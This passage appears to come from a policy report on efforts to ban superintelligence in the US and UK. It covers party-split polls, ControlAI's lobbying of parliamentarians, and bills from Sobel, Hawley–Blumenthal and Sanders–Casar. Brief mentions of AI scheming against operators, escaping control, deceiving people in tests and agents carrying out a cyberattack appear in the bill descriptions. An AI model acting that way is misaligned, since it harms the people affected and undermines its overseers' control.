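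This is encouraging for supporters of the MIRI agreement because it shows that an international agency does not automatically put Republicans off. The finding may not carry over to superintelligence, though, because autonomous weapons are built to kill people, and a treaty against them would not deprive anyone of chatbots or promised medical cures.

| Date | Question | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
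|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | The government should regulate AI strictly | 66% | 54% | 12 |
| June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| 2025 | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | 88% | 79% | 9 |
| July–August 2025 | Government test for AI that makes important decisions | 81% | 84% | −3 |
| July–August 2025 | Treaty against lethal autonomous weapons | 77% | 75% | 2 |
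| October 2025 | AI is very or extremely risky for society | 49% | 47% | 2 |

The negative gap means that more Republicans than Democrats agreed. The table cannot show a trend over the year, because each row comes from a different question. In 2025 a majority of Republicans supported each policy in the table, and all of the gaps were much smaller than those on immigration or abortion.

### How the wording changes the answer

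Few people have thought much about a ban on superintelligence, so small changes to a question can change the result. Polls about the Future of Life Institute's pause letter were an early example. In spring 2023, YouGov asked Americans in three ways about a pause on certain kinds of AI development, and 58–61% supported it. YouGov told some respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research group, then asked 2,444 adults a more neutral version, which said only that "some" had signed and added the view of others who disagreed. Support fell to 51%, with 25% opposed.

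Rethink Priorities suggested that the neutral wording might explain the drop, but this is uncertain. One of YouGov's versions also included an opposing statement, and 60% still supported the pause. The two pollsters also recruited people differently, which alone could account for several points.

Polls differed much more on whether AI would do more good or more harm. In early 2023, 9% of people told Monmouth University that they expected more good. A few months later, 48% told Rethink Priorities the same. Monmouth had described AI as computers that can think for themselves, which may have made people picture something hostile. The two polls also offered different answer choices.

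In 2023, Rethink Priorities found that Democrats were more supportive than Republicans of a federal agency to regulate AI, but it found no difference between the parties over a pause. It suggested that respondents might have assumed companies would pause voluntarily, without government involvement. If so, a poll about a voluntary pause may underestimate how much the parties would disagree about a legal prohibition.

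Wording still mattered in 2026, when pollsters asked whether AI was developing too quickly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% agreed in February. *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026) reports that only 44% agreed in an April survey for Politico by Public First, a London research firm. In May, 71% agreed in a YouGov poll. The firms probably offered different answer choices or reached different people, since public opinion is unlikely to have fallen by 19 points and then risen by 27 in three months.

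The answer options can also affect whether a poll shows a partisan contest. In April, Fox News (2026) asked 1,001 registered voters which party would handle AI better, and nearly all picked one, with 51% choosing the Democrats and 46% the Republicans. When the Associated Press and the research centre NORC let people say in September that they trusted neither party on AI, about four in ten did.

### Caution against competition with China

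Opponents of a ban usually raise competition with China first, so some pollsters have asked people to weigh that concern against caution. In December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters whether AI should be developed carefully to manage the risks or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. About eight in ten chose caution and two in ten chose speed. Majorities of both parties preferred caution, though the share was larger among Democrats. A Democratic and a Republican polling firm ran the survey together, so it is unlikely that either side tilted the wording.

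Caution was still a fairly easy choice in the Fox poll, because a careful approach sounds sensible and the question did not say that America would fall behind. Gallup's question mentioned a drawback, slower development, but did not mention China. Only 9% of Gallup's respondents preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Fox's mention of China might explain why its figure for speed was higher, but Fox polled registered voters while Gallup polled all adults, and the wording differed in other ways.

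In the Gallup survey, 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 80% wanted to keep the safety rules, so at least 59% held both views. Neither poll shows which view they would give up if a ban forced them to choose.

Republicans are likely to find this choice harder. In late September 2026, AP-NORC found that they were more likely than Democrats to rate economic growth and competition with countries like China as highly important aims for AI policy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Most people in both parties rated keeping AI under human control as highly important. About eight in ten adults overall did so, while slightly under half gave competing with China the same rating.

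Gallup found a wider split over working with other countries. Among Democrats, 58% wanted the United States to develop AI with a broad group of allies and friendly countries, compared with 30% of Republicans. But only 19% of Republicans wanted the United States to work alone, so many of the rest preferred a smaller group of close allies or were unsure. Under the MIRI agreement, Republicans would have to accept an arrangement with China, which is much harder to win support for than one with Britain or Japan. Republican support for a treaty on autonomous weapons suggests that winning their support is possible, but the Maryland question did not mention Chinese inspectors.

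### Whether the gap widened in 2026

The parties differed by 12 points on strict regulation in April 2025, and by 24 points early in 2026 on whether the government had done too little to regulate AI. These figures don't show that the gap doubled, because the questions were different. Saying in 2026 that the government has done too little means criticising the Trump administration, which a Republican may be reluctant to do even if they want stricter rules.

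The best evidence comes from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, which asked the same questions twice. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) describes the first round, a survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds the second round, a survey of 1,320 in June and July. Because 1,241 people took part both times, changes are unlikely to come from a different mix of respondents.

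| Question | Democrats, spring | Republicans, spring | Gap | Democrats, summer | Republicans, summer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | 24 | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| AI will have a negative impact on the United States | 45% | 38% | 7 | 41% | 36% | 5 |
| Opposed to new data centres in their area | 57% | 39% | 18 | 69% | 54% | 15 |

On all three questions, the gap between the parties was slightly smaller in summer than in spring. The changes are too small to prove that the parties were moving together, but they don't suggest that the parties were moving apart. Opposition to data centres rose by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans in about four months. This shows that opinions on an AI issue can change quickly in both parties at once, even while a Republican president is encouraging the industry to build.

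By contrast, the gap between the parties widened in The Economist's polls with YouGov. In a poll that ended on 1 June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly (YouGov, 2026). In late July, a poll that appears to have asked the same question found 68% and 56% (YouGov, 2026). The gap grew from 5 points to 12, mostly because the Republican share fell by 10.

This could be the start of a split, but it could also be chance. The July poll had 1,559 respondents. If about 500 belonged to each party, the gap could easily move by as much as ten points between two polls even if nobody changed their mind. Asking the same question in a third or fourth poll would help settle which it is.

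By late September, AP-NORC found a 22-point gap on a similar question, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans saying that AI was developing "too fast". The gaps in the three polls, taken over four months, were 5, 12 and 22 points, but the last two cannot be fairly compared. Almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose one of the three speeds offered, whereas about one in ten in the July YouGov poll did not, and the two organisations recruit respondents differently.

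The overall figure was 65% in the first poll, 63% in the second and 64% in the third. If the gap between the parties did grow, it grew while the national average barely changed, as happened during Clinton's campaign on global warming in 1997.

Other results from 2026 are consistent with a slow shift among Republicans. In a poll with Harris, Axios (2026) found that 44% of Republicans but only 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year. Axios suggested that Trump's embrace of the technology might be reassuring Republicans, which would be an example of a party cue. But people often misremember what they used to think, so Republicans who like Trump's policy may report a change of opinion that didn't happen. Democrats were also somewhat more likely than Republicans to expect AI to harm their careers (40% to 32%), which gives them a separate reason to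 be more pessimistic.

The evidence that the gap between the parties widened in 2026 is weak. There is slightly stronger evidence that Republicans, who were the more worried party for several years after 2021, no longer are. Pew found the two parties equally worried in June 2025, and in 2026 Annenberg, YouGov and AP-NORC all found Democrats more worried.

### A pause in September 2026

Politico and Public First surveyed 2,064 adults between 13 and 15 September 2026 and asked directly about a pause. They grouped respondents by their 2024 vote instead of by party, which leaves out people who did not vote. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks. Another 40% of Trump voters wanted development to continue, so support for a pause led by only 4 points among them, compared with 30 points among Harris voters.

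The article, which comes from Glenn Beck's company, emphasises how much the two sides agree. That is a fair description of their fear of extinction, but a less fair one of their views on the pause.

| View in September 2026 | Harris voters | Trump voters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | 17% | 0 |
| AI poses a significant risk of destroying humanity | 26% | 17% | 9 |
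| AI poses a moderate risk of destroying humanity | 29% | 27% | 2 |
| Development should pause | 58% | 44% | 14 |

In the first three rows combined, 72% of Harris voters and 61% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk, a gap of 11 points. The gap over the pause was only three points wider. Most of the disagreement about what to do could therefore come from different views of how dangerous AI is, rather than from a particular Republican dislike of pauses. The figures fit better with majorities in both parties being worried to different degrees than with both parties sharing the same fear and differing only over the remedy.

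The poll's timing limits what it can show about party leaders, because Trump made his "HOAX" remark midway through the three days of interviews. Some respondents had answered before he spoke, and many of the rest probably had not heard about it. The 44% is better treated as a baseline for comparison with answers to the same question some months later.

Politico's overall figure of 48% is also not directly comparable with the 64% who had supported a pause in Bryson Gillette's survey a year before, so the difference does not show that support had collapsed. Bryson Gillette's respondents had read about the risks first, and the pause they considered would end once AI was proven safe. In April, Public First had also found unusually few people who thought AI was developing too quickly, so its surveys may produce lower figures in general.

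Politico's earlier results help explain why Trump voters were evenly divided over a pause. *Poll* (2026) reports that in a May survey they split 42% to 42% on whether the benefits of AI outweigh the risks. Only 13% wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating the industry. About three quarters wanted either strict rules or broad principles that companies could work out for themselves, but that is a loose category, and an AI company might be happy with the second option.

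### Support for a ban in 2026

Polls on a ban remained rare, and most of the striking numbers came from supporters of one. The progressive outlet Common Dreams ran the headline *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) while Sanders was promoting his bill. The 68% could include people who care only about the bill's pause or only about its ban.

Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters on the subject again in late September 2026. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. The 58% is not evidence of a fall from the previous year's 64%, because the earlier survey covered all adults and let them choose to wait for proof of safety. Someone who wanted to wait could reasonably have answered the new question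 either way.

The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that commissions polls, reports in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) that majorities of likely voters in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to a deregulatory approach in June 2026. It also found that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. That figure is weaker evidence of support than it appears, because it is hard to think of a reason to oppose an off switch without being told its drawbacks.

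Pollsters that were not campaigning on the issue found more restrained opinions. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) concluded that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, even though most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. In its poll at the end of May, YouGov asked about the thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's book without naming the source. Only 22% agreed that everyone on Earth would die if anybody built a superintelligence, and 50% disagreed.

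A person can reject that forecast and still favour a ban, because a small chance of extinction may be reason enough or because they worry about jobs. Public support for prohibition, where it exists, therefore mostly does not rest on MIRI's argument. That support may also be less firm than the headline figures suggest, since people who want AI to slow down could be satisfied by safety tests and a few well-publicised delays, and then see no need for a treaty.

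### What happens when the question names a politician

In spring 2026, the Annenberg researchers asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better job than Trump on eight issues. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, but more than twice as wide as the partisan gap in the same survey over whether the government had done too little to regulate AI. Respondents were partly judging the two politicians, and few Republicans would prefer Harris on any issue.

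In each party, 22% of respondents said that Harris would have done about the same as Trump on AI regulation, compared with 6–7% on immigration and 10–11% on the economy. The Annenberg Public Policy Center suggests that AI regulation is too new an issue to have established party lines. This explanation is consistent with Zaller's account of how opinions form.

By late September, party loyalty on AI was still weak. In the AP-NORC poll, only about half of Republicans and half of Democrats thought their own party was better equipped to handle the issue, and roughly three in ten in each party thought neither was. Among all adults, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

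## What legislators did

Legislators take a bigger risk than survey respondents by supporting a ban on superintelligence, because constituents, donors and party managers can hold a sponsored bill against them. Britain has the longest record of campaigners asking individual legislators to take a position, because ControlAI started there about a year before the October 2025 statement.

### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

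García Martínez, who leads the campaign, describes it in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. ControlAI began asking British parliamentarians for support in September 2024 and approached them systematically from November. It had no contacts in Parliament, so it wrote to as many members as it could to ask for meetings.

By February 2026 she had held more than 150 meetings, of which 140 were first briefings and the rest were follow-ups. Parliamentarians attended 126 of the first briefings, and only their staff attended the other 14. Members of the House of Commons (MPs) made up 42% of the sample, members of the House of Lords 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, who could add their names to the campaign but could not vote on a bill in Westminster, 22%.

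At these meetings, usually two ControlAI employees explained why they thought superintelligence could cause human extinction. They asked the parliamentarian to support a public statement of four sentences:

1. Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of major AI firms want the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority.
2. Specialised AIs, such as those for science and medicine, "boost growth, innovation, and public services".
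3. "Superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security."
4. The UK can secure the benefits and mitigate the risks by "delivering on its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

Some MPs and staffers who saw ControlAI's text early on predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but ControlAI kept the word. The first ten supporters were the hardest to win, and numbers then grew steadily with each round of briefings. After 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began introducing their colleagues to ControlAI, and meetings became easier to get.

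lgonza estimates that more than 10,000 emails from ControlAI's British subscribers directly produced only five to ten signatures. The campaign passed 100 supporters in December 2025, according to California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*. By 5 May 2026 it had 125, including 93 in Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords.

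### How many of them agreed

ControlAI reports on its page about its British work that it has briefed over 150 parliamentarians and has over 100 supporters. The ratio of these figures, about two in three, overstates how often the briefings persuaded people, because some supporters signed by email without a meeting or had already signed when their meeting started.

lgonza excludes both groups and gives a rate of about 48.5%. Applied to the 140 first briefings, it would mean that about 68 people signed because of a meeting, so roughly a third of the first hundred supporters must have signed some other way. About half is therefore the best estimate of how many people ControlAI persuaded in person. The rate among all parliamentarians would probably be lower, because someone who accepts a meeting about superintelligence is likely to be more interested than someone who ignores the invitation.

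ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* gives a larger figure of over 200 parliamentarians briefed, and reports a coalition of more than 110 British lawmakers. The larger figure probably includes other countries, such as Canada, so the two numbers can't be used to calculate the share of briefed lawmakers who joined the coalition.

### Which parties they came from

ControlAI describes its supporters as cross-party. In May 2026 its public list included 44 MPs, 44 peers and 32 members of the devolved legislatures, a few short of lgonza's total. The list gives their chambers but not their parties. The table groups the 44 MPs by the party they were elected for in 2024.

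| Party | MPs who signed | MPs elected in 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 25 | 411 | 6% |
| Conservative | 3 | 121 | 2% |
| Liberal Democrat | 1 | 72 | 1% |
| Scottish National Party | 5 | 9 | 56% |
| Green | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Plaid Cymru (Wales) | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Alliance and SDLP (Northern Ireland) | 2 | 3 | 67% |
| Reform UK | 0 | 5 | 0% |

Every Green and Plaid Cymru MP signed, but only three Conservative MPs did. In the Lords, at least 15 of the 44 peers who signed were Conservatives, including Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI. Peers never face voters, so signing may have been less politically risky for Conservatives there than in the Commons. ControlAI may also have met few Conservative MPs, but it does not publish how many members of each party it met.

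García Martínez found that meetings with different parties felt similar, which she had not expected. A lawmaker's background in computer science, or interest in other problems that need coordination, such as the environment, mattered more than party. Her impression is useful evidence of how lawmakers reacted to the argument, but lawmakers can react similarly in private and still differ in what they will sign.

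### From regulation to prohibition

The statement's signatories accepted that superintelligence would endanger national security, and asked the government to introduce regulation that Labour had already promised. The statement does not mention a ban, and the signatories did not commit themselves to any bill. A Labour MP could sign it without contradicting party policy, and an opposition MP could use it to complain that Labour had broken its promise.

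According to García Martínez, ControlAI deliberately sought to make the danger of superintelligence common knowledge first, and raised the case for prohibition as parliamentarians came to understand the problem.

Some legislators went further and called for a ban. *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, a 2025 opinion piece in the Labour publication LabourList, asked the government to make "the pursuit of superintelligence illegal". In a Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026*, a peer urged ministers to prevent its development in Britain and champion an international prohibition. Lord Hunt, a Labour peer who had signed ControlAI's statement, made a similar case in February in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. He also cited the October 2025 statement and its two conditions.

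On 18 March 2026, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who had signed the statement, and colleagues from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru proposed a more modest measure than a ban. Their amendment to a government cyber security bill would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Its text, in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, also defined superintelligence, which would have been new in law. Eleven MPs sponsored the amendment.

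Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, later proposed a similar power in the House of Lords, as TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reports. An emergency power places little burden on AI companies unless something goes wrong, which may explain why it attracted sponsors from several parties. The government still rejected the idea.

### The British bill to ban superintelligence

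Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. Miotti calls it the world's first bill to prohibit superintelligence and says it had cross-party support. According to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*, ControlAI wrote the draft with Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer.

The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage British security because it can overpower, displace or get around the people responsible for protecting the country. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft that predates the bill's introduction, lists these as the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The definition avoids comparing machines with humans across a list of cognitive tasks, but, as with the definition in the MIRI agreement, it would be hard to prove in court that a system meets it.

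ControlAI's draft therefore also restricts what it calls precursors, which are steps on the way to superintelligence:

- **Computing power.** The government would register the main providers of AI computing power, and they would have to record who used it and why.
- **Dangerous skills.** Developers would have to take precautions against improving a system's ability to hack computers, manipulate people, obtain money or develop dangerous technology without meaningful human control.
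- **Automated AI research.** Nobody could intentionally work towards AI systems that do a substantial part of AI research without a person approving each important stage.

Under the draft, anyone who intentionally or recklessly developed superintelligence could go to prison for life, and a company could pay up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. The same penalties would apply to automated AI research. AI companies say their models do a growing share of their research, so the draft would affect work under way in 2026 as well as future systems.

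On the day Sobel introduced the bill, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government refused to support it but was exploring narrower measures on national security. A week later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to change course. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the government did not consider a ban the right approach.

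The letter offers a rough test of whether people who accept regulation will also accept a ban. If everyone who signed it came from the 93 Westminster supporters of ControlAI's statement, about three quarters of those supporters went from backing regulation to backing a ban. That would be a surprisingly small drop in support, given how much further a ban goes. The share may be lower, since some of the letter's signatories may not have signed the statement.

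The Commons scheduled the bill's second reading, the first debate on its principles, for 13 November 2026. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* describes the bill as unlikely to get much further without government support. Sobel's proposal is a private member's bill, one introduced by an individual MP, and such bills rarely become law because they get little parliamentary time. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* makes the same point. Sobel did not promise that the bill would pass, but argued that it would force the government to "reckon with the threats on our doorstep". He also wanted Britain to put AI safety on the agenda when it chaired the G20 the following year.

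MPs kept raising the subject. Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, planned to use a debate on 26 October to ask for limits on superintelligence and an international agreement (Mansfield, 2026).

Britain's main division over a ban was between backbenchers and ministers, with the Labour government turning down a bill that a Labour MP had proposed. British legislators had also received two years of briefings by then. ControlAI's American team was much smaller. According to lgonza, the equivalent of about 1.2 full-time employees had briefed 18 members of Congress and the staff of more than 90 congressional offices in about nine months.

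### Testing before prohibition in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025, a few weeks before the October statement. It was the first major bipartisan bill in Congress to mention superintelligence, and it would have had AI systems tested rather than banned.

The bill would require the Department of Energy to start a testing programme within 90 days, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Every developer that used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model would have to take part. That is five times the estimated computation for GPT-4, so GPT-4 would have been exempt. The department could demand a developer's code, training data and model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves).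 A developer that refused could not release the model, even as a free download, and would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

Testers would look for signs that a system might escape control, scheme against its operators or help an enemy build weapons. The department would have 360 days from the bill's enactment to propose a permanent oversight system, which could include licensing. If tests suggested that superintelligence was likely to arise, the department would also have to present options for government control, "including potential nationalization".

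Hawley and Blumenthal took superintelligence seriously enough to consider nationalising the companies that might build it, but they left the decision about a ban to a later Congress. According to Biometric Update, their bill would require developers to have their models tested before release but set no fixed standard for the models to pass. Nationalisation would not necessarily stop the work either, because a government could take over a laboratory and continue the work itself.

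Even so, months after Vance's speech in Paris, Hawley, a Republican senator, proposed a bill whose mandatory tests and daily fines would impose real costs on the industry.

In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The vote, sometimes cited as a sign of bipartisan concern about AI, shows that senators of both parties wanted to keep state regulation possible. But a senator could have voted that way to protect children or musicians in their own state, without having any view on superintelligence.

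### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar announced a bill for an outright ban, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 3 September 2026, nearly a year after the October 2025 statement. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for such a ban. Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House bill, H.R. 10538, the next day.

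The bill has two definitions of superintelligence, and a system would need to meet only one. According to Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the first covers AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

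The first definition sets a much lower bar than the October 2025 statement, which requires AI to outperform all humans. Matching human performance across a broad range of tasks is closer to what many people call artificial general intelligence. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its model Astra, and the company's president said it might qualify. A court could therefore have to decide whether the permanent ban applied to a product that people were already using. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes the test as surpassing human abilities in most fields, a higher bar than the summary's wording, and a court's choice between the two readings would greatly affect the industry.

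The ban would also cover systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify their own functions. The deception criterion is broad, since current models can already deceive people in tests. Casar nevertheless said the bill would leave most AI alone, and he praised medical breakthroughs.

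A separate part of the bill would pause the development of advanced AI, generally systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. That threshold, which could change each year, is a tenth of Hawley and Blumenthal's. At 10²⁵ operations, ControlAI's brief would require a licence instead of a pause.

During the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune covered systems, or deploy any they had not already released. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. After that, developers would have to submit plans before building an advanced system and get approval before releasing it. An administration that disliked the department could delay filling its posts, but this would prolong the pause.

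People who recklessly broke certain provisions could face fines and up to 20 years in prison. Others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. The new department would also work with the State Department on international agreements against superintelligence.

Unlike the October 2025 statement, the bill includes a pause and sets no conditions for ending the ban. Someone who signed the statement could therefore reject the bill without changing their mind.

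### Whether any Republican has sponsored a ban

Sanders is an independent who sits with the Democrats. Casar, a Texas Democrat, chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. The Standard names Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, as another original sponsor. News reports name no Republican sponsors, and no Republican in Congress appears to have introduced a separate bill to ban superintelligence.

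Press coverage suggests that Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence had no Republican sponsor. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) presents the bill as a priority for progressives in Congress and a demand on future Democratic presidential candidates. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* also describes it as a sign of how the party's progressive wing thinks. Reporters and the bill's supporters would both have had good reason to mention a Republican sponsor.

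Republicans were willing to sponsor other AI bills with Democrats, as the table shows.

| Bill | Main demand | Republican sponsor | Democratic or independent sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (September 2025) | Mandatory tests for models above 10²⁶ operations | Hawley | Blumenthal |
| Stop Rogue AI Act (September 2026) | Voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely | Mike Lawler | Josh Gottheimer |
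| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (September 2026) | Permanent ban, with a pause above 10²⁵ operations | None named | Sanders, Casar, Ansari |

Lawler and Gottheimer introduced their bill on the day that Sanders announced his, according to Common Dreams. In July, OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that act with little supervision, had attacked another company. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus* reports that Hawley responded to the attack with a letter asking OpenAI 16 questions and called the company's conduct "reckless". Neither Lawler nor Hawley, both Republicans, joined Sanders's proposed ban.

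Most Democrats did not lead the push for a ban either. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Wes Moore and Gavin Newsom, the governors of Maryland and California and both potential presidential candidates, chose state regulation. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but preferred "a more measured approach".

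ControlAI was seeking sponsors in both parties, and Miotti writes that it had shared its own draft with their congressional offices for months. The draft would prohibit superintelligence but let other AI development continue, so it might suit a Republican better than the pause proposed by Sanders and Casar. Miotti also cites Vice President Vance's advice to AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop". But Vance could say this without supporting a law, and no Republican office has introduced ControlAI's draft so far.

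### After the November 2026 elections

Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections. Ansari then called for the party to put a pause, regulation and a ban at the top of its agenda "on day 1". S. 5493 was still with the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and H.R. 10538 was still with the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform.

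Unless the current Congress passes them, both bills will expire when the new one meets in January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democratic control would make hearings and committee votes much easier to arrange, but a ban would still need many Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, and because Trump opposes such restrictions, a ban might also need two thirds of both chambers to override a veto. Landes also doubts that all Democrats would support a bill with 20-year prison sentences.

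CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported in October 2026 that Congress had yet to pass a federal AI law, so milder measures had not passed either. Anthropic was offering legislators a draft bill that would let a court block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of very serious harm, such as more than $1 billion in damage. In the new Congress, supporters of a ban will therefore compete with people proposing much less restrictive AI laws.

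### Two readings of the record

On one reading of this record, support for a ban narrows to one side as commitments become more demanding. Signing a statement was relatively easy for Bannon and Moore, and Republicans such as Blackburn and Roy could speak at the Pro-Human Assembly without endorsing anything. Hawley went further and proposed mandatory testing. When Sanders and Casar wrote a permanent ban with a pause and prison sentences, only people on the left signed on. This is roughly what Sunstein's account of agreement without shared reasons predicts.

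The cost of the commitment cannot fully explain why Republicans avoided the Sanders–Casar bill, because a bill from Hawley, a Republican, would have fined uncooperative companies at least $1 million a day. Republicans may have objected to other parts of the Sanders–Casar bill, such as the new federal department, or to Sanders himself, who had insulted President Trump a week before introducing it. Even a Republican who favoured tough limits might have seen no use for the bill if, like Bannon, they wanted executive action instead of legislation. Because the bill combined the ban with a pause and a new department, its reception does not show how many Republicans would have rejected the ban alone.

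The other reading is that legislation follows public support after a delay. A few members propose a bill, more join over several years, and the early list of sponsors is a poor guide to the final vote. British climate policy shows how long this can take even when a campaign succeeds. Friends of the Earth started its campaign for a climate law in May 2005, and lgonza notes that 412 MPs eventually signed a motion in support. The government announced a bill after 18 months, and it became law in November 2008, three and a half years after the campaign began. The first American bill came 11 months after the October 2025 statement, which is not slow by comparison.

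But a delay alone does not explain why all the named sponsors came from one side. If the parties were equally willing and equally slow, we might expect at least one Republican among the first sponsors, as there was on both of the milder bills. However, three named sponsors are too few to establish a pattern, especially since two were prominent progressives who naturally turned to their allies first. Delay is also a plausible explanation only if there is public demand for legislators to follow. Polls show broad demand for safety rules but weaker and less certain demand for a ban, so Congress could satisfy much of the public with something closer to Hawley's bill.

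There is some evidence for both readings in Britain. More than 70 parliamentarians asked for a ban after others had spent two years building support for regulation, which looks like a delay. But few of the MPs who signed even the mild statement were Conservatives, which looks more as if cross-party support was limited from the start.

In the United States, the first reading fits slightly better so far, because the Republicans who cooperated on AI did not back a ban. The next Congress will be a better test. If dozens of Democrats join a new version of the Sanders–Casar bill and no Republican does, the case for a partisan split will be much stronger. If a Republican introduces a ban without the pause and the new department, it will seem that Republicans objected mainly to the rest of the bill.

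## Who opposed a ban, and on what grounds

The reasons given for opposing a ban came mostly from outside Congress. The lack of Republican sponsors in Congress does not show why people opposed one, because a politician can decline to sponsor a ban without giving a reason. The best-known critics in 2025 were policy advisers, investors and technology writers. Those who argued directly against a ban were replying to the October 2025 statement.

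### The critics of 2025

Dean Ball made the fullest case against the statement. He was a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and had helped write Trump's AI Action Plan as an adviser in the White House science office. Soon after the statement's release he called it counterproductive and silly, as thezvi reports, and argued that any workable version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI and a former partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, endorsed Ball's criticism and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter. Krishnan later put questions to its supporters, and the newsletter *AI #140* called some of these questions the right ones to ask.

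On 25 October 2025, Mindplex's opinion piece *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* called the proposed ban futile and potentially dangerous. In November, Dean Ball debated Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, on Shapira's podcast *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*.

David Sacks, the most senior critic in the administration, aimed his remarks at the AI safety movement and the public mood. In August 2025, two months before the statement, he said that "Doomer narratives were wrong" because five American companies were competing closely and no single model dominated (Axios, *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, 2025). In mid-October he said that the United States was in an AI race and that China was its chief competitor, a remark that Fortune (2025) placed within his quarrel with Anthropic. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) covers his claim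 in November that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" with $1 billion behind it was turning people against AI. By January 2026 he was warning that pessimism could make America lose the race (Bove, *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*, 2026). Sacks would presumably have opposed all three documents, but he made none of these remarks in reply to a particular proposal.

Some of Ball's arguments apply more strongly to *A Narrow Path* and the MIRI agreement than to the single sentence he was answering. Neither he nor Krishnan was judging these longer texts, though starship006 had already criticised *A Narrow Path*.

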